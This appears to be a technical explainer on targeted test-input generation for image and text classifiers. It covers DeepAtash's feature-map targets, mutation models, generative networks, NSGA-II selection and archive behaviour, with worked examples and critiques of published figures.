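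The map doesn't show whether a cell is empty because its feature combination is impossible or because no input with that combination has been found yet. For DeepAtash, Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore chose white targets, which are empty cells, only from the neighbourhood of filled cells. A filled neighbour shows that digits with almost the right features exist, and a small mutation may move one into the empty cell. The target may still be impossible, because the limit of what a digit can look like may lie between the two cells.

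DeepAtash produced failing inputs in all six white target cells, which shows that these cells can be filled. However, the researchers had adjusted its settings in preliminary runs so that it could reach the target cells. The result is therefore little evidence of whether empty cells further out can be filled, and the tuning may have affected the size of DeepAtash's apparent advantage over DeepHyperion.

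Dividing features into cells can also draw testers towards unnatural inputs. According to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), critics of earlier coverage measures for neural networks said that cutting a continuous space into discrete parts produces a space where natural inputs are sparse and adversarial ones abundant. A tester who targets every white cell on a feature map runs a similar risk.

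### What "under-represented" meant in the experiments

Without data from real operation, Zohdinasab and colleagues called a cell under-represented if it contained few inputs from DeepHyperion's own runs.

A cell can collect few digits during the search without being rare in the training set. DeepHyperion picks parents from filled cells, each of which holds one digit, so a cell that matches hundreds of training images is about as likely to supply the next parent as a cell that matches one. The number of digits a cell collects depends mainly on how many filled cells surround it and how easily a mutation can land in it. A rare handwriting style may therefore collect many inputs, and a common one may collect few because small changes quickly push a digit out of the cell.

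White targets have the same problem, because they contained no inputs from DeepHyperion but some may have contained ordinary training digits. The earlier experiment with DeepHyperion-CS compared generated inputs directly with the training set, so the researchers could have selected cells the same way.

"Fewer than average" is also an easy condition to meet. If a few cells near the middle of the map collect most of the inputs, they raise the average, and most other cells fall below it. At the 95% level, a dark cell must also hold at least eight inputs, so no dark target was close to empty.

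The DeepAtash experiments test whether a focused search can produce failures in cells that a broad search seldom visits, not whether it can fill the gaps in a training set that would cause errors in use. Those gaps may overlap with the seldom-visited cells, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Choosing targets from field data

A tester who has inputs from real use can place them on the same map as the training set, with the same cell boundaries, and look for cells that are common in use and rare in training. If a cell holds 5% of the digits from real use and 0.1% of the training digits, that combination of features is 50 times as common in use as in training. This calculation does not use DeepHyperion's counts.

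The images must be prepared in the same way. A scanner that produces brighter strokes would raise every digit's luminosity, and the tester might mistake this for a change in handwriting. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that machine-learning developers collect data in conditions as close as possible to those of operation and define the variables that describe those conditions, such as brightness and weather. If there are no field data yet, these definitions can at least supply the features and their expected ranges.

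Orientation, luminosity and moves can be computed from the image alone, so the tester can count field digits without labelling them. Making a separate map for each class is harder because the tester needs to know each digit's correct class. The network's prediction is a poor substitute, since a "5" misclassified as a "6" would end up on the wrong map, and misclassified digits matter most. One solution is to count all classes on a single map and label digits only from the cells that stand out.

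The labels also give the error rate in use, which DeepHyperion's failure probability can't provide. If the tester labels 50 field digits from one cell and the network has misread 10, its estimated error rate there is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 33%. The tester can label fewer inputs by choosing the sample more carefully. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) used what the network had learned about the inputs to estimate accuracy, and needed only about half as many labelled examples.

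Multiplying a cell's share of the field data by its error rate gives its contribution to the overall error rate. A cell with 5% of the digits and a 20% error rate accounts for 10 errors per 1,000 digits, while one with 0.1% of the digits and a 90% error rate accounts for fewer than one. If the aim is to reduce errors, the common cell is the better target, even though DeepHyperion's map might mark it as grey and the rarer one as dark. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2021) makes the same argument about adversarial examples: testing that ignores how people will use the software is likely to use its limited resources on failures they will rarely meet.

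Frequency shouldn't be the only criterion, however. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) argues that training data must include enough examples of less common categories, even if the data as a whole are representative. One of its examples is camera software that classified the open eyes of many Asian people as closed because its training data contained too few East Asian faces. Even a small group of users can have a strong claim to a classifier that works for them. The tester can give a cell representing such a group extra weight or set a minimum number of examples for it.

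A tester with more than two features can check them in pairs to avoid an unmanageably large grid. Five features make ten pairs, and ten maps of 625 cells have only 6,250 cells. Combinatorial interaction testing checks whether the data include every combination of values for small groups of features, such as pairs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* applied it to MNIST to build training and test sets and to decide which images to label. Checking pairs can miss a weakness that appears only when three features occur together, as in thin, left-leaning digits with a gap.

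If even one correctly measured digit from the field falls in a white cell that the training set and DeepHyperion both left empty, that feature combination is possible. Once labelled, the digit can also serve as a seed already inside the target cell.

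## Building a model of the input that can be mutated

Once the tester has chosen a target cell, the search needs a model of the input that it can change in small steps while keeping the input meaningful. Zohdinasab and colleagues built such models by hand for digits and film reviews, while testers who work with photographs use generative networks.

### Redrawing a digit

DeepAtash uses the tracing program Potrace, which takes a black-and-white version of the 28 × 28 image and draws a smooth contour around the digit. The contour is a chain of Bézier curves, and a few control points define each curve. A cubic Bézier curve has four. It runs from *P*₀ to *P*₃, and the two points in between pull it to one side:

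*B*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)³*P*₀ + 3(1 − *t*)²*t* *P*₁ + 3(1 − *t*)*t*² *P*₂ + *t*³*P*₃

*B*(*t*) traces the curve as *t* goes from 0 to 1. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "3" with 13 control points, which are stored as 26 numbers instead of 784 pixels.

To mutate a digit, DeepAtash picks one control point at random, shifts it and redraws the image. The published settings limit the shift to between 0.01 and 0.6 units. If a unit is the width of a pixel, the effect is slight. The formula gives *P*₁ a weight of at most 4/9, at *t* = 1/3, so shifting *P*₁ by 0.6 moves the curve by no more than 0.27 of a pixel. Shifting an end point moves that end of the curve by the full 0.6 and also bends the neighbouring curve.

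Potrace traces the edges of a stroke, not the path of the pen, so moving one point makes the stroke thicker or thinner at that spot. Luminosity, the number of bright pixels, is therefore easy to raise or lower. Slant is harder to change. If a digit 20 pixels tall goes from upright to a slope of 0.5, its top must shift 5 pixels one way and its bottom 5 pixels the other. At 0.6 pixels per mutation, a point at the top needs at least nine moves, and the points below it must move too. Each mutant must also stay close to its seed, so a strong slant is easier to reach from a digit that already leans.

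Shifting the points on either side of a gap in the stroke widens or narrows the gap, which changes the moves metric. Opening a gap in an unbroken stroke takes more mutations, because two opposite edges have to meet first. The search can't put a bar through a "7", because shifting points doesn't add new ones, and it can't alter the background or the shading of the ink.

Redrawing can also remove shading. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) note that DeepJanus, an earlier tool that also moves control points, produces only black or white pixels. Strokes in MNIST have grey edges, so a classifier might misclassify a redrawn digit just because its edges are hard. A tester can check for this by redrawing every seed without moving any control points and discarding those that the classifier then misclassifies.

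### Editing a review

For film reviews, DeepAtash edits the words directly. It can replace a word with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It can add "and" and a synonym after an adjective, so that "a gripping film" becomes "a gripping and absorbing film". Or it can repeat a whole sentence. The definitions of the three features show what each edit can do:

| Edit | Positive and negative words | Verbs |
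|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | Up or down by one, if the two words differ in listed polarity | Hardly ever change |
| Add "and" and a synonym | Up by one, if the synonym has a listed polarity | Hardly ever change |
| Repeat a sentence | Up by the number in the sentence | Up by the number in the sentence |

None of these edits deletes anything, so the verb count can rise but can rarely fall. To reach a cell for reviews with few verbs, the search must start from a review with few verbs. The counts of positive and negative words can fall, but only one word at a time. DeepAtash also rejects a review if its sentiment word count has changed by more than five. The choice of seeds therefore matters a great deal, and the experiments used reviews already near the target.

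Repeating a sentence also changes several features of a review at once. Repeating "The plot is dull but the cast is wonderful" adds one negative word, one positive word and two verbs. If the target requires more verbs but the same number of sentiment words, the search has to find a neutral sentence to repeat. The result may look odd, since few reviewers write the same sentence twice.

Synonyms cause two further problems. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so "a bright child" can become "a bright and shining child". The classifier in the experiments also has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so replacing a key adjective with a synonym outside that vocabulary can amount to deleting the adjective. This exposes a real weakness in how the classifier handles rare words, but it has little to do with the target cell.

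### Using explanations to choose the edit

DeepAtash picks its control points and words at random. XMutant instead picks the ones that matter most to the classifier's current answer. It relies on explanation methods, which estimate how much each pixel or word influenced a prediction. For an image, the estimates form a heatmap *H*. XMutant groups the pixels around the control points and gives each control point a weight:

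*w* = Σ *H*(*p*) / max(1, *d*(*p*))

The sum runs over the pixels *p* in the point's group, and *d*(*p*) is a pixel's distance from the control point. If a group has one pixel with a heat of 0.9 next to the control point and another with a heat of 0.3 three pixels away, the weight is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. A higher weight gives the point a higher chance of selection. XMutant then moves the selected point towards the centre of the heat in its group:

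*c* = Σ *H*(*p*) *p* / Σ *H*(*p*)

The 2026 journal version of *XMutant* reports tests on 1,977 MNIST digits from all ten classes, with DeepJanus as the unguided comparison. These are the shares of digits that the classifier got wrong, using an explanation method called SmoothGrad:

| How the tool mutates | After 200 mutations | After 1,000 mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Random point, random direction | 15% | 70% |
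| Guided point, random direction | 24% | 78% |
| Guided point, guided direction | 77% | 99% |

Choosing the direction helps far more than choosing the point, which helps a little. Computing the heatmaps made each step 87% slower, but the guided search still reached failures several times faster. Ten people looked at a sample of the misclassified digits and recognised about 90% as digits but only about 70% as the intended digit, so roughly 30% of the apparent failures were not failures. DeepJanus did worse on both measures.

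On 174 film reviews, random edits produced a misclassification within 100 steps in 32% of cases, and guided edits did so in 76%. The guided edits used Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals. LIME, which needs only the network's outputs, reached the same rate but added more than 200 times the computation of an ordinary step. In a check of the edited reviews, GPT-4o mini classified at least 89% as meaningful, and its label matched the original in at least 75%.

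XMutant inserts "and" plus a synonym only after words that weigh against the current prediction. In a favourable review, these will often be negative words, so the edit often adds another negative word. This would suit a search for favourable reviews full of negative words, but the tester would need to count those words separately, because a word's influence on the network can differ from its polarity in the lexicon.

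XMutant keeps mutating an input until the classifier fails, wherever on the feature map that happens. It has no fitness function and doesn't aim at a target cell. A focused search could use XMutant's guided mutation and keep its own fitness functions to stay near the target. These goals may conflict, however, because the mutation that most disrupts the classifier may also move the digit out of the cell.

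### Generators for photographs

Tracing outlines works poorly beyond simple drawings. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, DeepJanus took an average of 105 seconds per 15,000 classifier predictions, compared with 4 seconds on MNIST. Weißl and colleagues explain that its mutations depend on certain patterns in the traced outline, and the program repeats failed attempts when those patterns are missing. Tracing can't produce a usable model for the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 or the photographs in ImageNet.

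A generative network can serve as the input model instead. The three main kinds differ in what the search mutates and where the label comes from.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that vector. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt images, plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution. The penalty makes the latent space smooth, so a small change to the vector usually makes a small change to the decoded image. The search encodes a labelled photograph, changes its vector and decodes the result.

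A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random vectors into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. A standard GAN has no encoder, so the search starts from a random vector rather than a labelled photograph. A conditional GAN also takes a class as input, and the tester assumes the generated image shows that class.

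A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. The search mutates the starting noise, and the class named in the prompt is the label.

### Comparing the three kinds

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, put all three kinds into the same genetic algorithm. It mutates a latent vector *z* by adding random noise to every number in it:

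*z*′ = *z* + *δε*

Each entry of *ε* comes from a standard normal distribution, and *δ* sets the size of the step. If a round brings no improvement, the program doubles *δ*, and after an improvement it returns to the original value. The initial step was either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the range of values in the model's latent vectors. The program kept 25 candidates and ran for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first misclassification. Each generator supplied 100 seeds per task, and the search used those that the classifier got right. Two people then judged every misclassified image. With the larger step, the numbers of failures that both people accepted as valid and correctly labelled were:

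| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The simpler generators did better on digits, and the diffusion model did better on everything else. According to the paper's text, the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many correctly labelled failures as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the paper's counts, 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, give a ratio of about seven.

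These numbers are much lower than the raw misclassification counts. On MNIST, the VAE search produced a misclassified image from each of the 99 usable seeds, but the assessors accepted only 73 of the images as digits and 36 as the right digit. Counting changed predictions without looking at the images would overstate the VAE's success almost threefold.

The VAE reconstructed photographs poorly. Before the search began, the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bear images rebuilt by the VAE. The other 86 were useless as seeds, because an error on one of them would have shown a weakness of the VAE rather than of the classifier.

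Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clearly harming validity or labels. The effect varied a good deal between tasks. On MNIST, the larger step raised the VAE's usable failures from 2 to 36. On house numbers, it reduced the diffusion model's usable failures from 15 to 4, even though misclassifications rose from 66 to 95. A tester should try several step sizes and have people look at a few dozen images from each.

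The benchmark gave every generator the same number of rounds, which favours slow ones. The diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to produce an ImageNet picture, and the GAN took 0.02 seconds. For the pizza pictures, the published averages work out at about ten minutes of image generation per failure for the diffusion model and 25 seconds for the GAN. If the programs generated one image at a time, the GAN would therefore produce about 64 usable failures in an hour and the diffusion model about 5. But assessors would also have to sort out about 80 unusable images from the GAN, whereas they would reject only one image in seven from the diffusion model.

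The models compare differently on training time. On a single graphics card, the GAN for ImageNet took 15 days to train and the VAE took 42 hours. The diffusion model took 30 minutes per class, because the researchers only fine-tuned an existing model, Stable Diffusion. This also makes the comparison less even, since Stable Diffusion had already been trained on far more pictures than the others, and its fine-tuning covered one class at a time.

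### Mixing and shifting parts of a picture

Adding noise to a whole latent vector changes everything in the picture a little. A StyleGAN allows finer changes because it first converts the random vector into a layered one. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

Mimicry, the tool by Weißl and colleagues, blends two images layer by layer:

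*w*′ = *κw*₀ + (1 − *κ*)*w*₁

Here *w*₀ belongs to the original image and *w*₁ to an image of another class, and each layer has its own value of *κ*. If a classifier ranks "6" second for a picture of a "5", Mimicry generates a "6" and blends some of it into the "5". An optimiser then adjusts the values of *κ* until the classifier's confidence in the two classes is nearly equal. With confidences of 0.48 and 0.45, for example, the score to minimise is (0.48 − 0.45) / (0.48 + 0.45) ≈ 0.03. Because Mimicry searches for borderline inputs, the classifier still labels some of the resulting images correctly.

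A blend of two digits can also be ambiguous to people. On MNIST, assessors saw the original digit in 46% of Mimicry's images and the other digit in 42%. For DeepJanus, which moves control points, they saw the original digit in 69% of images. On the study's ten ImageNet classes, mostly fish and birds, only 19% of Mimicry's images kept their original label. These percentages are rough, since about 20 people assessed ten images per method on each dataset, but they suggest that blending towards another class is a poor way to get correctly labelled failures.

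Detect, the tool by Chen and colleagues, changes numbers inside the layers of the same type of generator. Their StyleGAN has 9,088 of these numbers, called channels, and many of them control a single visible attribute, such as the shape of the eyebrows. Detect first estimates which channels most affect the classifier's output. It then changes each of the strongest ones by a fixed amount and keeps those that cut the classifier's confidence by at least 40%. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compares the images before and after the change. For a classifier that detects glasses, it checks whether the change affected the glasses. If only the eyebrows changed, the original label still applies.

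Across 50 faces, Detect took about 1.3 seconds per result for the glasses task, while Mimicry took 97. Detect also changed the images much less, with an average image distance of 0.08 against 0.25. Detect's images came much closer to the classifier's decision boundary on glasses, Mimicry's came closer on cars, and neither method was clearly better on dog breeds. Cars may need coarser changes than a single channel can make.

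*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* introduced LATTE, a tool that generates images without a gradual search. It uses a variant of the VAE whose latent vectors can contain only entries from a fixed codebook. LATTE encodes a seed and an anchor, a real image from another class, and divides the line between the two encodings into ten equal steps. By default, it moves three steps along the line, replaces the result with the nearest codebook entries, and decodes them into an image. Each anchor gives one new image, and a seed can have thousands of anchors.

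On one MNIST classifier, LATTE changed the prediction for 2,875 images, compared with 2,314 for Mimicry and 298 for SINVAD, an older VAE-based tool. LATTE was also the fastest, taking 8 seconds, compared with 39 for Mimicry and 11 for SINVAD. But nobody checked whether the mutated images still matched their original labels. If an image has moved 30% of the way from a "3" to an "8", a new prediction of "8" may be correct, and the paper treats a changed prediction as a sign of instability rather than a definite error. The paper measures similarity with a distance computed by another neural network. By that measure, LATTE's images stayed closer to their seeds than the other tools' images did.

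The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives the budget both as 10,000 images for each of 100 seeds and as 10,000 in total, so the failure rate could be 0.3% or 29%. In another experiment with the same classifier and default settings, it reports over 4,300 failures. The ranking of the tools may well hold, but a tester shouldn't rely on the absolute figures.

### Steering towards a named feature

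The input models give the tester very different amounts of help in steering the search towards a named feature, such as a left lean:

| Input model | What the search changes | Control over a named feature |
|---|---|---|
| Traced outline | One control point | Indirect, through many small moves |
| VAE | The whole latent vector | None built in |
| Conditional GAN | The whole latent vector | The class only |
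| Diffusion model | The starting noise | The class, and perhaps features named in the prompt |
| StyleGAN layers (Mimicry) | How much of a second image each layer takes | Broad groups, such as shape or colour |
| StyleGAN channels (Detect) | One channel | Single attributes, found by trial |
| Codebook VAE (LATTE) | The distance moved towards an example | Whatever the example shows |

A program can steer a feature such as slant without controlling it directly, by measuring the slant of the decoded image after each mutation and keeping the candidates that are closer to the target. DeepTheia works this way with a generative network, although its features are derived automatically. However, adding noise to a whole latent vector changes slant, thickness and shape together, so many mutants improve one feature and worsen another.

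With a diffusion model, a tester could request a feature combination directly in the prompt, such as "a thin handwritten 5 leaning to the left". The benchmark doesn't show how well this works, because its prompts described only the type of image and its class. The tester would still have to measure the slant, because the prompt gives no exact range and the generator may not follow it.

Detect comes closest to giving each feature its own control, but it starts from what affects the classifier rather than from the feature the tester wants to change. To control slant, a tester could instead shift each channel on a few sample images, measure the slant, and keep the channels that change it most. This would still change some other attributes, because the channels don't separate attributes perfectly. Chen and colleagues cite a separation score of 0.75 for the channels, compared with 0.54 for the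 layered vectors that Mimicry uses.

Mimicry and LATTE always blend an input towards a different class, which can change its true label, but a tester could instead blend two inputs of the same class. To make an upright "5" lean left, the tester could blend it with another "5" that already leans left and, with a StyleGAN, restrict the blend to the layers that control shape. This needs at least one example with the right features, so if the target cell is empty, the tester would have to use one from a neighbouring cell.

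Learned generators have a deeper problem with rare features. In the benchmark, each generator learned from the same training set as the classifier, though Stable Diffusion had already been pretrained. If that set contains hardly any thin, left-leaning digits, the generator has as few examples to learn from as the classifier. The benchmark program also kept the latent values within the range seen in training, which helps keep the images realistic but makes unusual ones less likely. Control points don't have this limitation, since a curve can lean at any angle whether or not the data contain an example. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by taking generators trained on large general collections of faces, dogs and cars and fine-tuning them on a few thousand pictures from the task.

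### Rewriting text with a language model

For text, a large language model can do the job of the generative network used for photographs. The tester gives it a favourable review and asks for a version that is still favourable but contains ten negative words and at most twenty verbs. A program counts the negative words and verbs in the new review, works out its cell and, if the review misses the target, sends back the counts with a request for another attempt. Unlike DeepAtash's edits, a rewrite can delete verbs, turn praise into a double negative or describe a grim plot in an admiring review.

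Rewriting the whole review also makes its label less certain. A request for more negative words may turn a favourable review into a lukewarm one, and someone has to decide whether it still counts as favourable. In XMutant, the language model checks the edited reviews but doesn't write them. A model that does both may repeat its own misjudgement, so a tester should have people, or at least a different model, check the reviews.

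Rewritten reviews may also share a style that differs from that of film fans, which could itself cause the classifier to fail. A simple control is to have the model rewrite the same reviews without changing the number of negative words. If the classifier fails just as often on those, the number of negative words isn't the cause.

### Choosing an input model

A hand-built model is worth making when a few dozen numbers can describe the input and the tester needs features the data barely contain. Digits and simulated roads meet both conditions, and existing tools already include models for them. Hand-built models also run fast. On MNIST, where DeepJanus could trace the images easily, it took 4 seconds to make the same number of predictions that took Mimicry 79. The main drawback is the expert time needed to design the model and the rules for valid mutations, which is justified if the tester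 will use them for many target cells or many versions of a classifier.

For text, simple edits work well when a seed review is already near the target and needs only small changes. These edits are easy to inspect because the tester can see which words changed. A language model makes more sense when no seed is near the target, or when the target requires fewer verbs than the seeds have.

For photographs, a learned generator is the only practical option, and the best starting point is one already trained on a wider collection of images than the classifier's training set. A GAN is better when computing time is short because it produces more failures per hour, but a diffusion model wastes less of people's time when they have little to spend checking images. A VAE is enough for small, simple images, and its encoder lets the search start from a photograph with a known label. For targeting a visible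 attribute, such as a hairstyle or the lighting, a StyleGAN with separate channels offers the most control.

Two quick tests can show whether a generator is suitable before building a search around it. The first is to pass labelled images through the generator without mutating them, or to generate images of a known class, and count how many the classifier gets right. A result as low as the VAE's 14 teddy bears out of 100 rules the generator out. The second is to generate a thousand random images, measure their features and place them on the feature map. On MNIST this would take the benchmark's VAE less than a second and its diffusion model about 16 minutes. If no image lands in or near the target cell, the search will probably need a different generator, or a few real examples from that cell to fine-tune the current one.

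## Running the search toward a target cell

The search can begin once the tester has a target cell and an input model. DeepAtash, the 2023 tool by Zohdinasab and colleagues, keeps a population of candidates it is currently mutating and an archive of the best inputs it has found in or next to the target cell. It mutates only inputs in the population, so an input that stays in the archive but drops out of the population produces no more mutants.

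### One round of the search

For digits, the researchers supplied 800 fives from the MNIST test set as seeds. DeepAtash drew 100 of them at random as its first population, scored them, and then repeated these steps for an hour:

1. Copy all 100 candidates and mutate each copy by moving a control point. If the result is invalid, mutate the parent again.
2. Remove between 1 and 10 of the worst candidates from the old population and replace them with new ones made from seeds that are in neither the population nor the archive.
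3. Score the old candidates, the replacements and the mutants.
4. Update the archive with any that lie close enough to the target.
5. Select the best 100 of the 200 as the next population.

At the end of the hour, a final filter deletes every archived input that the classifier gets right, and the tester receives the rest.

The settings for film reviews were similar, but the seeds were 1,000 favourable reviews less than five cells away from the target. Zohdinasab and colleagues set this distance limit by raising it from zero in trial runs until the archive held a reasonable number of reviews.

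The replacements in step 2 keep the search from depending on its first 100 seeds. Each mutant must stay close to its original seed, so the descendants of a badly placed seed may never reach the target. The search replaces 5.5 candidates per round on average, so it would need at least 127 rounds to try the 700 seeds left out of the first population.

A replacement has no time to improve because it competes for a place in the same round. If 100 candidates are already on target and the search selects by distance alone, it immediately discards a replacement three cells away. Seeds near the target are therefore more useful than a large pool of distant ones.

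### The three fitness functions

DeepAtash scores each candidate on its distance from the target cell, its margin and its sparseness. It minimizes the distance and margin and maximizes the sparseness.

**Distance** is the number of cells between the candidate and the target, added up over the features. Suppose the target covers values of a feature from *l* up to but not including *u*, so its width is *s* = *u* − *l*. For a candidate with the value *f*, the distance along that feature is:

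| Position of the value | Distance |
|---|---|
| Below the cell (*f* < *l*) | ⌈(*l* − *f*) / *s*⌉ |
| Inside the cell (*l* ≤ *f* < *u*) | 0 |
| Exactly at the upper limit (*f* = *u*) | 1 |
| Above the cell (*f* > *u*) | ⌈(*f* − *u*) / *s*⌉ |

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For example, the target may be [2:6] × [6:8] and an input may have the feature values (8, 3). The first value, 8, is above its range, which is 4 wide, so its distance is ⌈(8 − 6)/4⌉ = 1. The second value, 3, is below its range, which is 2 wide, so its distance is ⌈(6 − 3)/2⌉ = 2. The total distance is 1 + 2 = 3.

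The printed formula is slightly wrong at some cell boundaries. Above the range from 2 to 6, the next cells run from 6 to 10 and from 10 to 14. A value of exactly 10 belongs to the second of these, two cells above the range, but the formula gives (10 − 6)/4 = 1. This matters most for word counts, which are whole numbers and often fall on a boundary. Subtracting the cell indices of the input and the target avoids the error.

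Rounding also hides progress. Suppose the target covers orientations from −0.6 to −0.4, and a mutation changes a digit's orientation from −0.05 to −0.15. The digit is now closer to the target, but its rounded distance is still 2. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) found that such flat stretches, where many candidates have the same score, are common in searches that generate tests for ordinary software and make those searches harder. A tester can select candidates by their unrounded distance and use rounding only to decide whether an input is on target.

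**Margin** is the same measure that DeepHyperion uses:

margin = *p*(correct class) − max *p*(other class)

A negative margin means a failure. The review classifier has only two classes, so a confidence of 0.7 in the correct one gives a margin of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

**Sparseness** is the distance from a candidate *x* to the most similar other input *y* in the archive *A*:

sparseness(*x*) = min dist(*x*, *y*), for *y* in *A* and *y* ≠ *x*

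If a digit is 1.2 away from one archived digit and 3.0 away from all the others, its sparseness is 1.2. The researchers tried three ways of measuring the distance between inputs:

| Measure | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Difference between the images, pixel by pixel | Number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other |
| Latent | Difference between the codes from a VAE | Difference between vectors from Doc2Vec, a network that represents a document as a list of numbers |
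| Explanation | Difference between heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the classifier | Difference between lists of each word's influence on the classifier |

Pixel distance can be misleading, because shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values but hardly changes how the digit looks. Latent distance is meant to ignore changes like this. The search uses the VAE only to measure distance, and still mutates digits by moving their control points.

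### Choosing the next population

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared two selection methods. The single-objective genetic algorithm (GA) ranks candidates only by distance from the target. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for searches with several objectives, uses all three scores.

Suppose that three candidates compete for two places in the population:

| Candidate | Distance | Margin | Sparseness | Classifier's answer |
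|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 1.2 | Correct |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Correct |
| C | 1 | −0.20 | 0.5 | Wrong |

The GA keeps A, which is in the target cell. B and C are equally far from that cell, so the GA ranks them equally and may discard C, the only failure.

NSGA-II sorts candidates into fronts. The first front contains every candidate that no other candidate Pareto-dominates. A dominates B because it is closer to the target, has a lower margin and is sparser. A does not dominate C, because C has a lower margin than A. A and C therefore form the first front and take the two places, while B is in the second front.

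When a front has more candidates than there are places left, NSGA-II prefers those with a high crowding distance, which means that few others in the front have similar scores. For each fitness function, it sorts the front by score and looks at the candidates just above and below:

crowding distance = Σ (next higher score − next lower score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The crowding distance sums a contribution from each of the three fitness functions. If the margins in the front range from −0.2 to 0.8 and a candidate's neighbours have margins of 0.1 and 0.3, the margin contributes (0.3 − 0.1)/1.0 = 0.2. Candidates with the highest or lowest score on any function get an infinite crowding distance, so NSGA-II ranks them ahead of the rest of the front.

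This rule can work against a focused search, because the candidate in the front that is farthest from the target also gets an infinite crowding distance. According to *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025), after the early rounds the first front usually has more candidates than there are places, so most selections depend on crowding distance. NSGA-II may therefore keep some inputs well outside the target to preserve variety.

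NSGA-II also has a more general weakness. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proved that it cannot efficiently find all the best compromises on a simple benchmark with more than two goals. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) explains that the usual crowding distance formula treats each goal separately. A candidate can therefore count as crowded because one input has a similar margin and another has a similar sparseness, even if both differ greatly from it overall. Zheng, Gao and Doerr proved that NSGA-II solves such benchmarks efficiently with their version, which measures the difference across all goals at once.

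DeepAtash has three goals, so it may suffer from the same weakness. But the benchmarks require the algorithm to find every good compromise, while a tester needs only inputs that are on target and misclassified. The DeepAtash code is public (*Replication Package*, 2023), so a tester could replace the crowding formula and compare the results.

### What the archive keeps and loses

The archive accepts inputs at a distance of 0 or 1 from the target cell. With two features, that means inputs in the target cell or in the four cells that share a side with it. While the archive has free places, DeepAtash adds every such input, whether or not the classifier classifies it correctly. The archive had room for 81 digits or 42 reviews.

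Once the archive is full, a new input competes with the worst entry, which is the one farthest from the target. If several entries are equally far away, the worst is the least sparse of them. DeepAtash then compares the two inputs in this order:

1. The input closer to the target wins.
2. If they are equally close, the one with the lower margin wins.
3. If their margins are also equal, the sparser one wins.

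Because the search compares distance first, a correctly classified input can replace a failure. Suppose inputs on target fill 79 of the 81 places, and B and C from the example fill the last two. C ranks last because it is as far from the target as B but less sparse. When A arrives, it replaces C because it is closer to the target. If the search stopped there, the final filter would delete A and B because the classifier gets them right, and the tester would receive none of the three.

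The result depends on the order of arrival. If A and B had taken the last two places, C would have replaced B, because C is equally close and has a lower margin. The tester would have received C.

A tester who wants failures only inside the target cell may not mind losing C. But the archive can also lose failures that are on target. When every entry is on target, the worst one is the least sparse, which may be a failure with a margin of −0.5. A new failure with a margin of −0.3 does not replace it, even if the archive also holds a correctly classified input. That input can stay until the final filter deletes it.

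Keeping a separate list of every failure in the target cell would prevent these losses. An MNIST image takes 784 bytes, so 10,000 images need less than 8 megabytes. The tester could choose a varied subset after the search.

The third rule probably has little effect in DeepAtash, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same margin. The 2023 paper doesn't mention a limit on negative margins like the one in DeepHyperion-CS. Such a limit would make all clear failures tie, and the search would then choose between them by sparseness. Without it, the archive favours digits that the network misclassifies more confidently, even if they closely resemble digits already in the archive.

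The size of the archive also limits how many failures the search can return. For one review target, the best configuration returned an average of 40.3 failures out of a possible 42. A larger archive might have shown a wider gap between that configuration and the others.

### Comparing the six configurations

The two selection methods and three distance measures give six configurations. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran each one ten times on nine digit targets and nine review targets, with an hour per run. They counted the failures close to the target, meaning in the target cell or the neighbouring cells that the archive accepts, and the failures on target. The averages per run were:

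| Selection and distance | Digits, close | Digits, on target | Reviews, close | Reviews, on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, input | 34.74 | 17.37 | 16.70 | 13.12 |
| NSGA-II, input | 29.28 | 6.94 | 19.60 | 13.70 |
| GA, latent | 33.56 | 17.20 | 15.81 | 11.86 |
| NSGA-II, latent | 40.99 | 15.97 | 26.80 | 19.51 |
| GA, explanation | 18.21 | 3.00 | about 15 | about 11 |
| NSGA-II, explanation | 22.56 | 2.68 | 18.21 | 10.80 |

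The rounded figures are averages recalculated from the results for the nine review targets. The published averages for that configuration mistakenly repeat those of NSGA-II with input distance, and *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) reprints the error.

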